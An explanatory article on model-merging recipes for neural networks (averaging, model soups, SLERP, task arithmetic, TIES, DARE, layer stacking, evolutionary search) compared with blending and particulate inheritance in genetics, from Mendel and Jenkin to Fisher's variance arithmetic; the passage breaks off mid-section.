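# Model merging and weight averaging: what a merged model inherits from its parents

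## What a merged model is, and what blending inheritance claimed

Model merging combines several trained neural networks into one by doing arithmetic on their weights, the numbers a network learns in training. The merged model is not trained further. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) contrasts merging with an ensemble, which runs every member on every input and combines the predictions. An ensemble of ten models takes about ten times as much compute to run as one model, while a merged model takes no more than any one of its parents, the models it was made from.

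The simplest merge is an average, and its effect on behaviour is hard to guess in advance. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released two large language models descended from an earlier one, DeepSeek-V3. The first, R1, reasons at length before it answers and writes a special marker between the reasoning and the answer. The second, V3-0324, does not write that marker. If someone averages the two models weight by weight, the result might write the marker in half of its answers, all of them, or none. It might also produce nonsense, since nobody chose the resulting weights.

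Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues (2025), in *Assembly of Experts*, built this merge many times with different shares of the two parents, and none of the merged models broke. To look for the habit, they made every answer open with the marker that begins a stretch of reasoning and counted how often the closing marker followed. Models with an R1 share of 0.504 or more usually wrote the closing marker, and models with a smaller share generally did not. Scores on reasoning tests, by contrast, rose gradually as R1's share grew. The merges therefore blended the parents' reasoning performance more or less smoothly but passed on the habit nearly whole or not at all.

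### Weights, base models and fine-tuning

Weights are "numerical parameters within an AI model" that help determine its output for a given input, according to the *Glossary* of NTIA, a United States telecommunications agency. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion of them, stored in its files as 91,991 separate tables. Training adjusts these numbers step by step so that the network makes fewer errors on its examples. A checkpoint is a copy of all the weights at one moment of training, so it preserves the model as it was then.

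A base model is a trained model that developers fine-tune to make several others. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of data or rewards, which changes the weights. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) describes it as ordinary training that starts from the weights the earlier training produced. The final weights depend on the details of the procedure, including the random seed. The seed sets the order of the examples, so two fine-tunings of one base model on the same data with different seeds end at somewhat different weights.

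A variant that takes less compute keeps the base model frozen and trains only a small set of extra weights on top of it, called a LoRA adapter. In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, a preprint that applies population genetics to families of AI models, Gilestro (2026) compares the base model to a shared textbook and the adapter to one specialist's notes in the margin. Several adapters can share one base, so specialists can also be merged by averaging their adapters.

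Plain averaging depends on the models sharing a common ancestor. When developers train two networks from scratch, chance determines which unit takes on which role, so a weight in one network has no particular relation to the weight at the same position in the other. Fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a little and, as Song and Zheng explain, preserves the roles the units had in the base model. So the weights of two models fine-tuned from the same base correspond position by position, and averaging them makes sense.

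### The averaging formula

Write $\theta_i$ for the full list of weights of parent $i$. The merged model's weights are

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \alpha_1\theta_1 + \alpha_2\theta_2 + \dots + \alpha_N\theta_N, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0, \quad \alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + \dots + \alpha_N = 1.$$

Each $\alpha_i$ is a merging coefficient, the share that parent $i$ has in the result. *Fuse to Forget* (Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava, 2023) uses this form, which applies to every weight separately. If a weight is 0.20 in one parent and 0.30 in the other, equal coefficients give 0.25, and coefficients of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.21.

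The choice of coefficients depends on the purpose of the merge. *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging* (2021) recommends equal shares of $1/N$ when all parents matter equally, and a larger share for one parent when the aim is to improve that model using a "donor". A coefficient of 1 for one parent and 0 for the rest returns that parent. Researchers can therefore change the coefficients in small steps from one parent to the other and test the model at each step, which is how Klagges and colleagues located the switch near 0.504.

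An equal average also shrinks any change unique to one parent. If fine-tuning raised a weight by 0.08 in one of four parents and left it unchanged in the others, the merged model has it raised by 0.02. Many merging methods try to avoid this, but *Unveiling the Mystery of Weight in Large Foundation Models* (2025) reviewed technical reports on large models and found that their developers still relied mostly on averaging.

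### Blending and particulate inheritance

Blending inheritance was the prevailing idea of heredity for much of the nineteenth century. *Population genetics* (2024) defines it as the idea that offspring show the average of their parents' traits and pass that average on. A red flower and a white flower would have pink offspring, the pink ones would have pink offspring, and the original red and white would not return. Rogers (2015), in *Rate of Adaptive Evolution under Blending Inheritance*, likens the common version of the theory to mixing paint. The engineer Fleeming Jenkin argued against Darwin that blending would dilute a rare, useful new trait over the generations before natural selection could spread it.

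In particulate inheritance, the theory that replaced blending inheritance, parents pass on discrete units, now known as genes, each either whole or not at all. The classic evidence comes from Gregor Mendel's paper on peas, which Abbott and Fairbanks (2016) translated anew in *Experiments on Plant Hybrids by Gregor Mendel*. Mendel crossed plants that had violet-red flowers with plants that had white ones, and the hybrids looked like the violet-red parent. Among 929 plants of the next generation, 705 had violet-red flowers and 224 had white ones, a ratio of about three to one, and the white was as white as before. He tested seven such pairs of characters and saw no transitional forms in any of these experiments.

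### Averaged weights and averaged behaviour

Red and white snapdragons have pink offspring, as the blending theory predicts, but when the pink plants breed with each other, some of their offspring are red and some are white. The hereditary units had stayed separate, and only their effects on petal color had mixed. A blended appearance is therefore poor evidence that the underlying units have blended. The mismatch is reversed in a merged model, where the weights are blended but the behavior may not be.

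In a plain average, the merged model's weights are by construction an average of its parents' weights, and as with mixed paint, the originals can't be recovered from the result. A merged weight of 0.25 could have come from parents with 0.20 and 0.30 or with 0.10 and 0.40. Whether the merged model's behaviour is also an average of its parents' behaviour is a separate question, which the formula doesn't settle. Gilestro explains that a network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so averaging the weights does not average the outputs.

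Averaging the weights of two networks does not necessarily average their behaviour, as a toy network with two weights shows. The network multiplies its input by the first weight, then multiplies the result by the second. One parent has the weights 1 and 3 and the other has 3 and 1, so both triple their input. The merged model has the weights 2 and 2, so it quadruples its input. Real networks chain many such multiplications with other non-linear steps in between, so researchers have to measure how far a merged model's behaviour is from the average of its parents' behaviour.

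A trait is any measurable property of a model's behaviour, such as a skill, a style, a bias or a tendency to refuse certain requests. Some traits have an obvious score, such as the share of questions a model answers correctly. Others need an instrument such as a questionnaire. *Personality Vector* (2025) gave merged models a standard 44-item personality questionnaire in the form of an interview and used a GPT model to score the replies on a five-point scale, after comparing such scores with human judgements. The midparent value of a trait is the mean of the parents' scores, and blending predicts that the merged model will have that score. Parents at 2 and 4 on the five-point scale have a midparent value of 3. If the parent at 2 has a share of 0.75 in the merge, blending predicts the weighted mean, 2.5.

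Wortsman and colleagues wrote the same comparison as a formula for two image classifiers with weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$:

$$\mathrm{Acc}\left(\tfrac12\theta_1 + \tfrac12\theta_2\right) - \tfrac12\left(\mathrm{Acc}(\theta_1) + \mathrm{Acc}(\theta_2)\right).$$

The first term is the accuracy of the averaged model, and the second is the average of the parents' accuracies. Blending predicts a difference of zero, and any other value counts against it.

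This test can be unreliable for two reasons. First, when the parents have similar scores, the midparent value is close to both, so a merged model that matches it may have blended the trait or just kept what the parents had in common. Second, a score is an average over many questions. A merged model with a refusal rate of 50% may refuse every request half of the time, or it may always refuse half of the requests and never refuse the rest. The second case looks much less like blending, but we can only distinguish the two by looking at the individual answers.

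### What can happen to a trait

A trait can come out of a merge in at least five ways.

1. The merged model lands near the midparent value. Of the findings so far, the reasoning scores of Klagges and colleagues come closest to this, since they climbed gradually with R1's share, though a gradual climb need not be a straight line.

2. One parent dominates, and the merged model scores like that parent although the other had a substantial share in the merge. Mendel's hybrids with their violet-red flowers are the model for this case.

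3. The trait cancels. Zaman and colleagues taught language models to judge film reviews and planted a different false shortcut in each, a rule that tied the verdict to certain artificial tokens in the text. Midway between two such parents the merged model had lost both shortcuts and could still judge the reviews.

4. The trait switches abruptly at some value of the merging coefficient, as the marker did near 0.504.

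5. The merged model ends up beyond both parents, above the better one or below the worse one. The best single image classifier that Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned from one large base model reached 90.78% on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, and an average of several reached 90.94%. The gain is small, but no amount of blending could produce it.

These outcomes are harder to tell apart in measurements than in theory. At a single coefficient, a trait that switches looks the same as a trait that one parent dominates, and we can separate them only by making a series of merges with different shares. If one parent has a habit and the other never acquired it, a merged model without the habit fits "cancelled" and "dominated by the second parent" equally well. Zaman and colleagues could speak of forgetting because each parent had its own shortcut and both shortcuts disappeared, so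 neither parent was dominant. Testing the base model also helps, because it shows whether a trait has returned to its level before any fine-tuning. Plant crosses have no equivalent of the base model.

The fifth outcome goes against what some researchers expected. Zaman and colleagues assumed that a merged model's score would broadly lie between its parents' lowest and highest scores, but in their experiments the accuracy on film reviews sometimes rose above both. Similarly, Mendel crossed pea plants with stems of 1 foot and 6 feet and got hybrids between 7 and 7.5 feet tall. He also noted ornamental hybrids with leaves of an intermediate form, so even the founding paper of particulate inheritance records more than one pattern. Mendel chose his seven characters because they were easy to tell apart, and left out those that differed only by "more or less", so his results may not hold for traits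 that vary by degree. The same caution applies to experiments on merging, because a planted shortcut that a model either follows or ignores is a far more clear-cut trait than friendliness or political leaning.

Evidence on these questions comes from theory, controlled experiments, and merged models in actual use. Theory, from genetics and the mathematics of neural networks, can show what must follow from certain assumptions, but not whether a given network meets them. In controlled experiments, researchers plant a known trait in one parent and not in another, so they know what there was to inherit, though the traits are often artificial and the models small. Merged models in actual use have realistic traits and are sometimes very large, but their parents usually differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to trace a trait to its source. Public repositories also hold only the merges that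 somebody thought worth uploading.

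## How merging recipes combine the parents' weights

Most merging recipes published since 2022 depart from the weighted average because it shrinks any change that only one parent has. Few people write the arithmetic themselves. *Arcee's MergeKit* (2024) introduced a free toolkit that people have used to merge thousands of models. The user lists the parents and the method in a short text file. MergeKit then loads the parents, matches their tables of weights by name and applies the chosen method (*LLMTailor*, 2026).

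A merging recipe is a rule for setting each weight in the merged model when the parents' values differ. It can average those values, use some kind of vote to choose the value, or copy one parent's value unchanged.

### Averaging along one training run

Researchers averaged weights long before they merged models. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) traces the idea to Ruppert in 1988 and Polyak in 1990, who averaged the successive states of a single optimisation run. Each training step uses only a small sample of the data, so the weights fluctuate around good values, and an average of many states is less noisy than the last state alone. *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* (2018) adapted the method to modern networks as stochastic weight averaging. The developer keeps the learning rate (the size of each step) high or varies it in cycles, and averages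 checkpoints from late in the run.

A common variant keeps a running average beside the model and updates it at every step:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta_{\text{avg}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta.$$

With $\alpha = 0.9$, the newest state has a 10% share and the state ten steps earlier has about 3.5%. Developers of large language models typically choose values much closer to 1, which spreads the shares over far more steps.

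The parents here are checkpoints from a single training run, and each merged weight is a mean of the corresponding weights in those checkpoints. In most versions the average isn't fed back into training, so computing it doesn't change the run. The method needs checkpoints from the middle of a run, but public repositories usually hold only the final model.

### Uniform and greedy soups

A model soup averages the final models of several runs. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, 72 times on ImageNet with randomly chosen training settings. The uniform soup is the plain average of all 72. Nothing in this recipe checks the ingredients, so a few fine-tunings that went badly can spoil the result, and here the uniform soup came out slightly below the best single model. The greedy soup adds a check:

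1. Hold back some labelled data (about 2% of the ImageNet training set in this case), score every model on it, and sort the models from best to worst.
2. Put the best model in the soup.
3. Average the next model with those already in the soup, and score the average on the held-back data.
4. Keep the newcomer if the score has not fallen, and otherwise discard it. Then go on to the next model.

A greedy soup averages its members equally, so each of five members has a weight of one fifth. The procedure starts from the best single model and keeps another candidate only if the score on held-back data doesn't fall. The soup therefore can't be worse than the best single model on that data, though it can be on new data. With 72 candidates, the procedure takes 71 tests, while trying every subset would take about $2^{72}$.

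The greedy soup therefore accepts or rejects each candidate as a whole and averages the weights of the accepted ones. A rejected model contributes nothing to the result, even if it was good at something the held-out data did not test.

### Means with unequal shares

Some recipes still average the parents' weights but give the parents unequal shares. Fisher-weighted averaging sets the shares separately for each weight, based on an estimate of how much each parent's predictions change when that weight changes. If the estimate is nine times as large for one parent as for the other, the first parent's value gets a 90% share of the average. Song and Zheng point out that the estimate requires sample data from each parent's training, which may be unavailable for a model from an outside source.

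Spherical linear interpolation, or SLERP, deals with a different side effect of averaging. It treats each parent's weights as an arrow. If two arrows of equal length stand at right angles, their midpoint is only 71% as long as either. SLERP moves along the arc between them instead of the straight line. It multiplies A's weights by a factor $u$ and B's by a factor $v$, then adds the two. If B's share is $\alpha$ and the angle between the arrows is $\Omega$, the factors are

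$$u = \frac{\sin((1-\alpha)\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}, \qquad v = \frac{\sin(\alpha\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}.$$ At right angles and with equal shares, both parents get a factor of 0.71 instead of 0.5, and the result keeps its full length. As the angle shrinks, the two factors approach the ordinary shares $1-\alpha$ and $\alpha$. Fine-tunings of one base model usually point in almost the same direction, so for them SLERP is close to a plain average. The recipe handles only two parents at a time.

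Each parent's share can also vary between layers, the successive stages through which a network passes its input. The *Amadeus-Verbo Technical Report* (2025) describes using SLERP to merge Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with versions trained in Brazilian Portuguese. The shares changed step by step across some layers and were equal in the others.

### Task arithmetic

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, worked with the changes that fine-tuning makes instead of the weights themselves. A task vector is the list of these changes, $\tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_{\text{base}}$. To merge several parents, they added up the task vectors, multiplied the sum by a scaling factor $\lambda$, and added the result to the base model:

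$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,(\tau_1 + \tau_2 + \dots + \tau_N).$$

They chose $\lambda$ by testing different values on held-back data. If $\lambda = 1/N$, the base weights cancel and the formula gives the plain average:

$$\theta_{\text{base}} + \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\theta_i - \theta_{\text{base}}) = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\theta_i.$$

A larger $\lambda$ moves the merged model further from the base model than averaging would. When there is no data for choosing $\lambda$, Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023) use a recommended value of 0.4 in *TIES-Merging*. In a merge of eight parents, this adds each parent's change at 40% of its size, compared with 12.5% in the plain average.

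For each weight, the rule adds up the parents' changes and multiplies the sum by a scaling factor $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$, a change that only one parent made is kept in full, but if three parents made the same change, the merged change is three times too large. Because the same $\lambda$ applies to every weight, its value is a compromise between keeping the first kind of change and correcting the second.

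Task vectors can also be subtracted. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model, which cut its share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%. Neither blending nor particulate inheritance has a counterpart, since no offspring takes a negative share of a parent. Ilharco and colleagues also combined task vectors by analogy. To get a model that judges the sentiment of Yelp reviews without any labelled Yelp data, they took the task vector for Amazon sentiment, added the vector of a model trained on plain Yelp text, and subtracted that of a model trained on plain Amazon text.

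### TIES: trim, elect a sign, merge

An invented illustration with three parents and four weights shows what goes wrong in a plain average. Suppose fine-tuning changed the weights of the base model as follows:

- A: (0.9, −0.1, 0.6, 0)
- B: (0.3, 0.8, −0.5, 0)
- C: (−0.6, 0.1, 0.4, 0)

The plain average of these changes is (0.2, 0.27, 0.17, 0). B changed the second weight a lot and the other two parents hardly changed it, so averaging shrinks B's change to a third. A and C changed the first weight in opposite directions, so their changes largely cancelled.

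Yadav and colleagues call these two problems redundancy and sign disagreement. They trimmed the task vectors of models fine-tuned for eleven tasks and found that, on average, the models performed about as well with only the largest 20% of their changes as with all of them. The remaining changes do little for a model's own task but can obscure another parent's important ones in an average. The signs often disagreed even among the largest changes, and more often as the number of parents grew. Their recipe, TIES, has three steps:

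1. Trim. Keep each parent's largest changes, regardless of sign, and set the rest to zero. The default is to keep 20%. With two of the four kept in the illustration, A becomes (0.9, 0, 0.6, 0), B becomes (0, 0.8, −0.5, 0) and C becomes (−0.6, 0, 0.4, 0).
2. Elect a sign. For each weight, add up the remaining changes and take the sign of the total. The totals are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5, so all three signs are positive. The fourth weight has no changes.
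3. Merge. For each weight, average only the non-zero changes that have the elected sign. The first weight gets 0.9 and the second 0.8. The third gets the mean of 0.6 and 0.4, which is 0.5.

The result is (0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0), which is multiplied by a scaling factor (1 by default) and added to the base model. B's private change of 0.8 is now kept in full, but other changes are lost. The sign vote removed C's −0.6 and B's −0.5, and trimming removed B's 0.3 on the first weight even though its sign matched the winning one.

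The second step, which Song and Zheng describe as majority voting, depends on the size of the changes rather than the number of parents. A change of 0.9 in one parent outweighs changes of −0.4 in two others. A parent whose fine-tuning moved the weights further, for instance because it ran longer, therefore has more influence.

### DARE: drop at random and rescale

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, dropped changes at random instead of by size. Their method, DARE, sets each change to zero with probability $p$ and divides the surviving changes by $1-p$. At $p = 0.9$, about nine in ten changes disappear and the rest become ten times as large. The expected value of a change $\Delta w$ stays the same:

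$$(1-p)\cdot\frac{\Delta w}{1-p} + p\cdot 0 = \Delta w.$$

Most operations in a language model multiply inputs by weights and add up the products, so the expected output of such an operation is unchanged too. Yu and colleagues found that they could drop 90% of the changes with little loss of performance, and up to 99% in models with 70 billion weights. Without the rescaling, dropping just 30% or 40% noticeably hurt the models. The method also depends on the changes being small. Ordinary fine-tuning usually moved a weight by no more than 0.002, but long further training on large amounts of text moved weights by around 0.03, and DARE then stopped working.

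DARE prepares the parents for another recipe, such as averaging, task arithmetic or TIES, to reduce collisions between their changes. If three parents each changed every weight and $p$ is 0.9, only about 27% of the weights still carry any change after DARE, and about nine in ten of those carry a change from a single parent.

DARE keeps or drops each weight change at random. In the illustration, B's change of 0.8 has a one in ten chance of surviving at $p = 0.9$. If it survives, DARE scales it up to 8, and averaging with the other two parents reduces it to 2.67. Otherwise it contributes nothing. Its mean contribution is 0.27, the same as in the plain average. So DARE followed by averaging blends the parents in expectation, but passes on individual changes in a more or less particulate way.

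### Whole layers from one parent

A recipe can also combine layers from different parents without changing their weights, as MergeKit's "passthrough" method does. Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, describe a hobbyist practice called Frankenmerging, which stacks layers from several models into a new one. The parents don't need a common base model, since the recipe doesn't average their weights. The new model can also have more layers than any of its parents, in which case it takes more compute to run than a model made by averaging.

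A copied layer may receive inputs unlike those it was trained on. Akiba and colleagues mention that swapping just two neighbouring layers of a language model makes it worse, and that Frankenmerges often produce no meaningful text.

Copying also works for much smaller parts. Song and Zheng describe Localize-and-Stitch, which looks for the roughly 1% of weights that matter most for each task and puts only those into the base model. Recipes that copy parts come closest to particulate inheritance, because each part is either copied whole or left out. But each of Mendel's units had a visible effect on the plant, whereas a copied layer may not bring any particular trait with it. Akiba and colleagues cite research suggesting that language models store knowledge in a distributed way.

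### Automated search for recipes

All of these recipes leave something to choose, such as the shares, the scaling factor, the proportion to trim or the layers to copy. Akiba and colleagues at Sakana AI in Tokyo used an evolutionary algorithm to make these choices. In *Mergenetic*, Minut, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) explain how such a search works. It begins with random recipes, each written as a list of numbers called its genotype. The program builds a merged model from each recipe and scores it on a test, and the score is the recipe's fitness. It then picks the fitter recipes, recombines and randomly alters them to make new ones, and repeats the cycle without changing the parents' weights.

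Akiba and colleagues first searched for the best way to mix one Japanese model and two models trained for mathematics, all descended from the same base model. They merged the models using DARE combined with TIES, which required two numbers for each parent, its share in the mix and the fraction of its changes to keep. The search tried 1,000 combinations of these numbers and scored each by the share of 1,069 mathematics questions in Japanese that the merged model answered correctly, with its reasoning in Japanese.

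In the winning recipe, the three parents had similar shares, but the shares added up to almost 2, so the merged model moved much further from the base model than any average of the parents would. TIES had also already removed the changes that lost the vote. The recipe is therefore a poor fit for the paper's diagram of the method, which compares this kind of merging to mixing red and blue to get purple.

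A second search, by Akiba and colleagues, chose whole layers. They put the two models' combined 64 layers in a row and repeated the row three times, and the search switched each of the 192 positions on or off. It also set scaling factors for the signals passing between layers, without which the merged model's accuracy fell by more than 20 percent. The best merged model used nearly all the first model's layers, followed by layers alternating between the two models. *Black-Box Optimization of Mixed Binary-Continuous Variables* (2026) describes this family of methods as activating some groups of weights instead of averaging all of them, and notes that nobody had formally analysed the structure of the search problem.

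Testing the merged models takes most of the time in a search for a good recipe. On a single consumer graphics card, Minut and colleagues could evaluate 0.67 merged models per hour with 1,000 test questions each, and about 17 per hour with 20 questions. At those rates, a search with 1,000 trials would take about two months with the longer test and two and a half days with the shorter one, though the shorter test gives a noisier score. Either search selects only for what its test measures, so a search for mathematical skill does not directly select for a merged model's tone or its tendency to refuse requests.

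### Recipes in use in 2026

The recipes above date from 2024 or earlier, and Song and Zheng list dozens of successors in their 2026 survey. Many newer methods set each parent's share separately for each layer, based on the size of the weights, so they need no test data. Others drop a different proportion of the changes in each layer, or look for conflicts in what the parents compute internally instead of in their weights. Some developers now merge checkpoints as part of training, in one case instead of gradually lowering the learning rate.

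The older recipes are still used as components. In 2025 Minut and colleagues tested six methods for their search library: soups, SLERP, task arithmetic, TIES, and DARE combined with each of the last two. According to the review mentioned earlier, plain averaging was still the usual choice in developers' technical reports on the largest models.

### The inheritance rule behind each recipe

The table shows the change in each of the four weights, relative to the base model, when each of six recipes merges the three invented parents.

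| Recipe | Change in the merged model | Rule for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform soup | (0.2, 0.27, 0.17, 0) | Mean |
| Greedy soup that rejected B | (0.15, 0, 0.5, 0) | Whole parents in or out, then mean |
| Task arithmetic with $\lambda = 1$ | (0.6, 0.8, 0.5, 0) | Sum |
| TIES, keeping two changes per parent | (0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0) | Vote by size, then mean of the agreeing changes |
| DARE with $p = 0.5$, then averaging (one possible draw) | (0.6, 0.6, −0.07, 0) | Lottery, equal to the mean in expectation |
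| First two weights from A, last two from B | (0.9, −0.1, −0.5, 0) | Copying |

DARE randomly kept A's first change and the second and third changes of both B and C, and doubled each one. A different draw would give different numbers, and the result varies far more with four weights than it would in a model with billions.

The uniform soup keeps a third of B's large change to the second weight, this draw of DARE keeps two-thirds, task arithmetic and TIES keep all of it, and the other two merges keep none. Merging recipes therefore follow different inheritance rules. Only plain averaging blends the weights, though some other recipes reduce to it in special cases, as task arithmetic does when $\lambda = 1/N$. If a trait survives undiluted in a TIES merge or a Frankenmerge, that is no evidence against blending, because the recipe did not blend the weights. Only plain averages, or recipes very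 close to them, can show whether blended weights also give blended behaviour.

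## Theory from genetics: what averaging does to traits over generations

A plain average of three parents keeps a third of any change that only one of them has. If the merged model becomes a parent, the next average shrinks the change again. Biologists and their critics studied repeated averaging long before neural networks existed, because many of them thought heredity worked that way, a theory called blending inheritance. Their arithmetic shows what a family of merged models would look like if models inherited traits this way.

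### Jenkin's objection to Darwin

*The Origin of Species*, Jenkin's anonymous review of Darwin's book in the *North British Review* of June 1867, divided variation into two kinds. The first was the small differences in leg length or hearing found in every animal, and Jenkin granted that natural selection could improve a useful organ by acting on them. His objection concerned the second kind, "sports", the rare individuals born with something new. Darwin learned who had written the review about a year and a half later, and by then he had judged it the most valuable critique of his book he had ever read, according to Morris (1994).

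In Jenkin's example, a million animals are born and 10,000 survive to breed. One of the million is a sport with twice the usual chance of survival. That chance is still only one in fifty, so the sport will probably die without offspring. If it survives, it has to mate with an ordinary animal, and Jenkin assumed their young would be intermediate between the two. The sport's 100% advantage therefore falls to 50% in its young, 25% in the next generation and 12.5% in the one after. On Jenkin's figures, only one or two animals of the line survive in each of the first generations, and their advantage is soon too small to matter. He illustrated the argument with an openly racist story about a shipwrecked white sailor whose descendants would never turn the population of a Black island white.

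Jenkin also considered the opposite case. If every descendant inherited the new trait in full, however distant the ancestor, the line would soon replace the old species. He thought this contradicted ordinary experience, since an animal that inherited everything undiluted would have to be both big like its father and little like its mother. He did not know of Mendel's answer, that an animal can carry two versions of a hereditary unit and show only one.

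### Why the argument is weaker than it looks

Jenkin mistakenly gave each surviving member of the line 100 young, but if 10,000 survivors produce a million young, each pair must have 200. With only 100 young per pair, and one in a hundred surviving, the population would halve in every generation. The Big Questions' blog post *Jenkin Off* (2009) remarks that on Jenkin's model all life on Earth would die out after a few generations. According to the University of Utah's student reading guide *Jenkin's “swamping” argument*, Davis pointed out the error in *The 'North British Review' and the Origin of species*. *Nature* printed Davis's reply in December 1871, and a copy survives among Darwin's papers.

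With 200 young per pair, the sport leaves 3 survivors with half its advantage, the next generation leaves 7.5 with a quarter of it, and the one after that leaves about 17 with an eighth. The number of animals multiplied by the advantage of each rises from 1.5 to 1.9 to 2.1, and levels off at about 2.4 times the sport's own advantage. So blending spreads the advantage over more and more animals without destroying it. Among 10,000 breeding animals, the average one ends up with 0.024% of the sport's advantage.

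One sport therefore changes the species very little. But if the same useful trait arises afresh in generation after generation, each new case raises the average a little further and gives selection variation to act on. Gilestro cites this as the reason Jenkin's arithmetic fails even under blending. This argument depends on a steady supply of new variation, and blending removes variation very quickly.

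### How fast averaging removes variety

Fisher (1930), in *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection*, calculated the speed. He measured variety by the variance, which is the mean of the squared deviations from the average. Let $x$ and $y$ be the amounts by which two parents deviate from the average of their species, counting only what they can pass on, and let $V$ be the variance among the parents. Under blending their offspring deviates by $\tfrac12(x+y)$. If $r$ is the correlation between mates, the variance among the offspring is

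$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\frac{x+y}{2}\right) = \frac{V + V + 2rV}{4} = \frac{1+r}{2}\,V.$$

When individuals mate at random, $r$ is zero and half of the variance is lost in one generation. Mating like with like slows the loss but doesn't stop it. Even at $r = 0.5$, when mates are about as similar as parent and child, a quarter of the variance is lost each generation.

If a species stays as varied as before, new variation must replace the lost half in every generation. Half of the variance would then be new, a quarter would be one generation old, and less than a thousandth could be ten generations old. Nearly every animal would have to be a mutant in many traits at once. Darwin made the first step of this argument in an unpublished 1842 essay, where he wrote that free crossing makes a breed uniform, and he concluded that something must continually cause new variation.

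The same calculation works for merges of more than two parents. The sum of $N$ unrelated deviations has variance $NV$. Dividing the sum by $N$ divides its variance by $N^2$, so the variance among the offspring is $V/N$, or a quarter of $V$ with four parents. If the parents have unequal shares, $V$ is multiplied by the sum of the squared merging coefficients. For two parents with shares of 0.9 and 0.1, that factor is 0.82, so the merge preserves much more variance than an equal one, where the factor is 0.5.

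Now suppose that each generation also gains new variance $M$, independent of what is already there:

$$V_{\text{next}} = \frac{V}{N} + M.$$

The variance stops changing when $V_{\text{next}} = V$, which gives

$$V = \frac{N}{N-1}\,M.$$

| Parents per merge | Variance left by one merge | Level at which variance settles | Share of that level added in the latest round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 2M | 50% |
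| 3 | 1/3 | 1.5M | 67% |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1.33M | 75% |
| 10 | 1/10 | 1.11M | 90% |

The initial variance soon stops mattering. If a family starts with a variance of 16 and gains 1 from new variation in each round, its variance falls to 9, 5.5, 3.75 and 2.9 over four rounds with two parents per merge, and to 5, 2.25, 1.6 and 1.4 with four. These values include the new variation added in each round. Just after a merge, the settled variance is lower by $M$, so with four parents it alternates between $0.33M$ and $1.33M$.

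For models, $M$ is the variance that fine-tuning adds between merges. If a developer merges repeatedly without further fine-tuning, $M$ is zero and the variance shrinks toward zero. $M$ depends on how much the fine-tunings differ from one another. Training every merged model on the same new data may change all of them a great deal but add little variance, because they all move in the same direction. Training each one on a different task adds much more.

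Fisher thought that blending in animals would need an implausible amount of mutation to replace the variation it removes. A developer can easily supply enough new variation in models by fine-tuning every member of a family in every generation, so Fisher's objection is no reason to rule out blending in merged models.

The calculation assumes that each merge draws its parents at random from a larger family. If a developer instead averages all the models into one, only one model remains and there is no variance to measure. The calculation is exact only for quantities that are actually averaged, such as each weight in a plain average, so it holds for a trait only if the trait also blends.

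### What particulate inheritance does instead

Under Mendel's scheme, variety has no built-in tendency to shrink. Fisher showed that if animals mate at random, the proportions of the three possible combinations of a gene with two versions stay the same as long as the ratio between the versions doesn't change. Chance slowly alters that ratio, but in a population of a million breeding animals it would take about 1.4 million generations to halve the variance, compared with one generation under blending.

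An animal with two different versions of a gene passes on one or the other intact, so variation hidden in the hybrid can reappear in its offspring. Fisher compared this hidden variation to potential energy. A merged model, by contrast, has only one number in each position, so it can't pass on its parents' separate values. Its developer can keep the parents' files, but the merged model doesn't contain them.

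Blending seemed right for so long partly because the two theories often predict the same averages. Charlesworth and Edwards (2018), in *A century of variance*, simulated a cross between two lines that differed in ten genes and had average trait values of 1 and 2. The first and second generations both averaged about 1.5, but the variance rose from 0.024 to 0.034. With 100 offspring per generation, that difference was barely significant. An experimenter with a handful of merged models can therefore check whether they score halfway between their parents, but can tell very little about whether their variety has shrunk.

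### Gilestro's inheritance model

Fisher's calculation suits traits that vary by degree, such as height. A language model may also lose a rare fact or an unusual skill entirely, and this kind of loss needs a different mathematical model. Gilestro represents what a language model knows as a list of items, each a capability, a fact or a way of behaving. Each item has a mass $p$, the probability that a single sample of the model's output will be that item.

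To produce a child, the simulation draws $n$ samples from the parent and sets the child's masses to the frequencies in the sample. If an item has a mass of 1% and turns up three times in 200 samples, its mass in the child is 1.5%. If it doesn't turn up, the child and all later generations lack it unless it comes in from outside. Geneticists call this process the Wright-Fisher model, which describes how gene frequencies drift by chance in a finite population. Diversity, measured as the chance that two samples are different items, falls on average by a fraction $1/n$ per generation. With 200 samples, it halves in about 138 generations.

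The developer can also add $m$ verified real examples to each generation's sample. Diversity then settles at a level set by this fresh supply, as with $M$ in the variance calculation. When real examples are a small minority, the level is about $2m/(2m+1)$ of the diversity in the real data, whatever the size of the rest of the sample. One real example per generation keeps two-thirds of the diversity, and ten keep 95%. Keeping a particular rare item takes far more real examples, because they help only if the item is among them. For an item that makes up one in ten thousand real examples, it takes about ten thousand real examples per generation.

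All of this is about children with a single parent. Trained networks copy less exactly than the simulation does, and Gilestro measured the difference in separate experiments.

### Several parents and a rare item

With several parents, the child could learn from one of them chosen at random or from the mean of all their output distributions. Gilestro's proposition is that the choice makes no difference for rare items, although the mean looks safer because an item that one parent has lost may survive in another.

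Suppose each of $N$ parents independently has the item with probability $q$, and the item's mass is $p$ in every parent that has it. The expected mass in a random parent is $qp$. In the mean of all the parents, the mass is $Kp/N$, where $K$ is the number of parents that have the item. Since $K$ is $qN$ on average, the expected mass is again $qp$, regardless of the number of parents.

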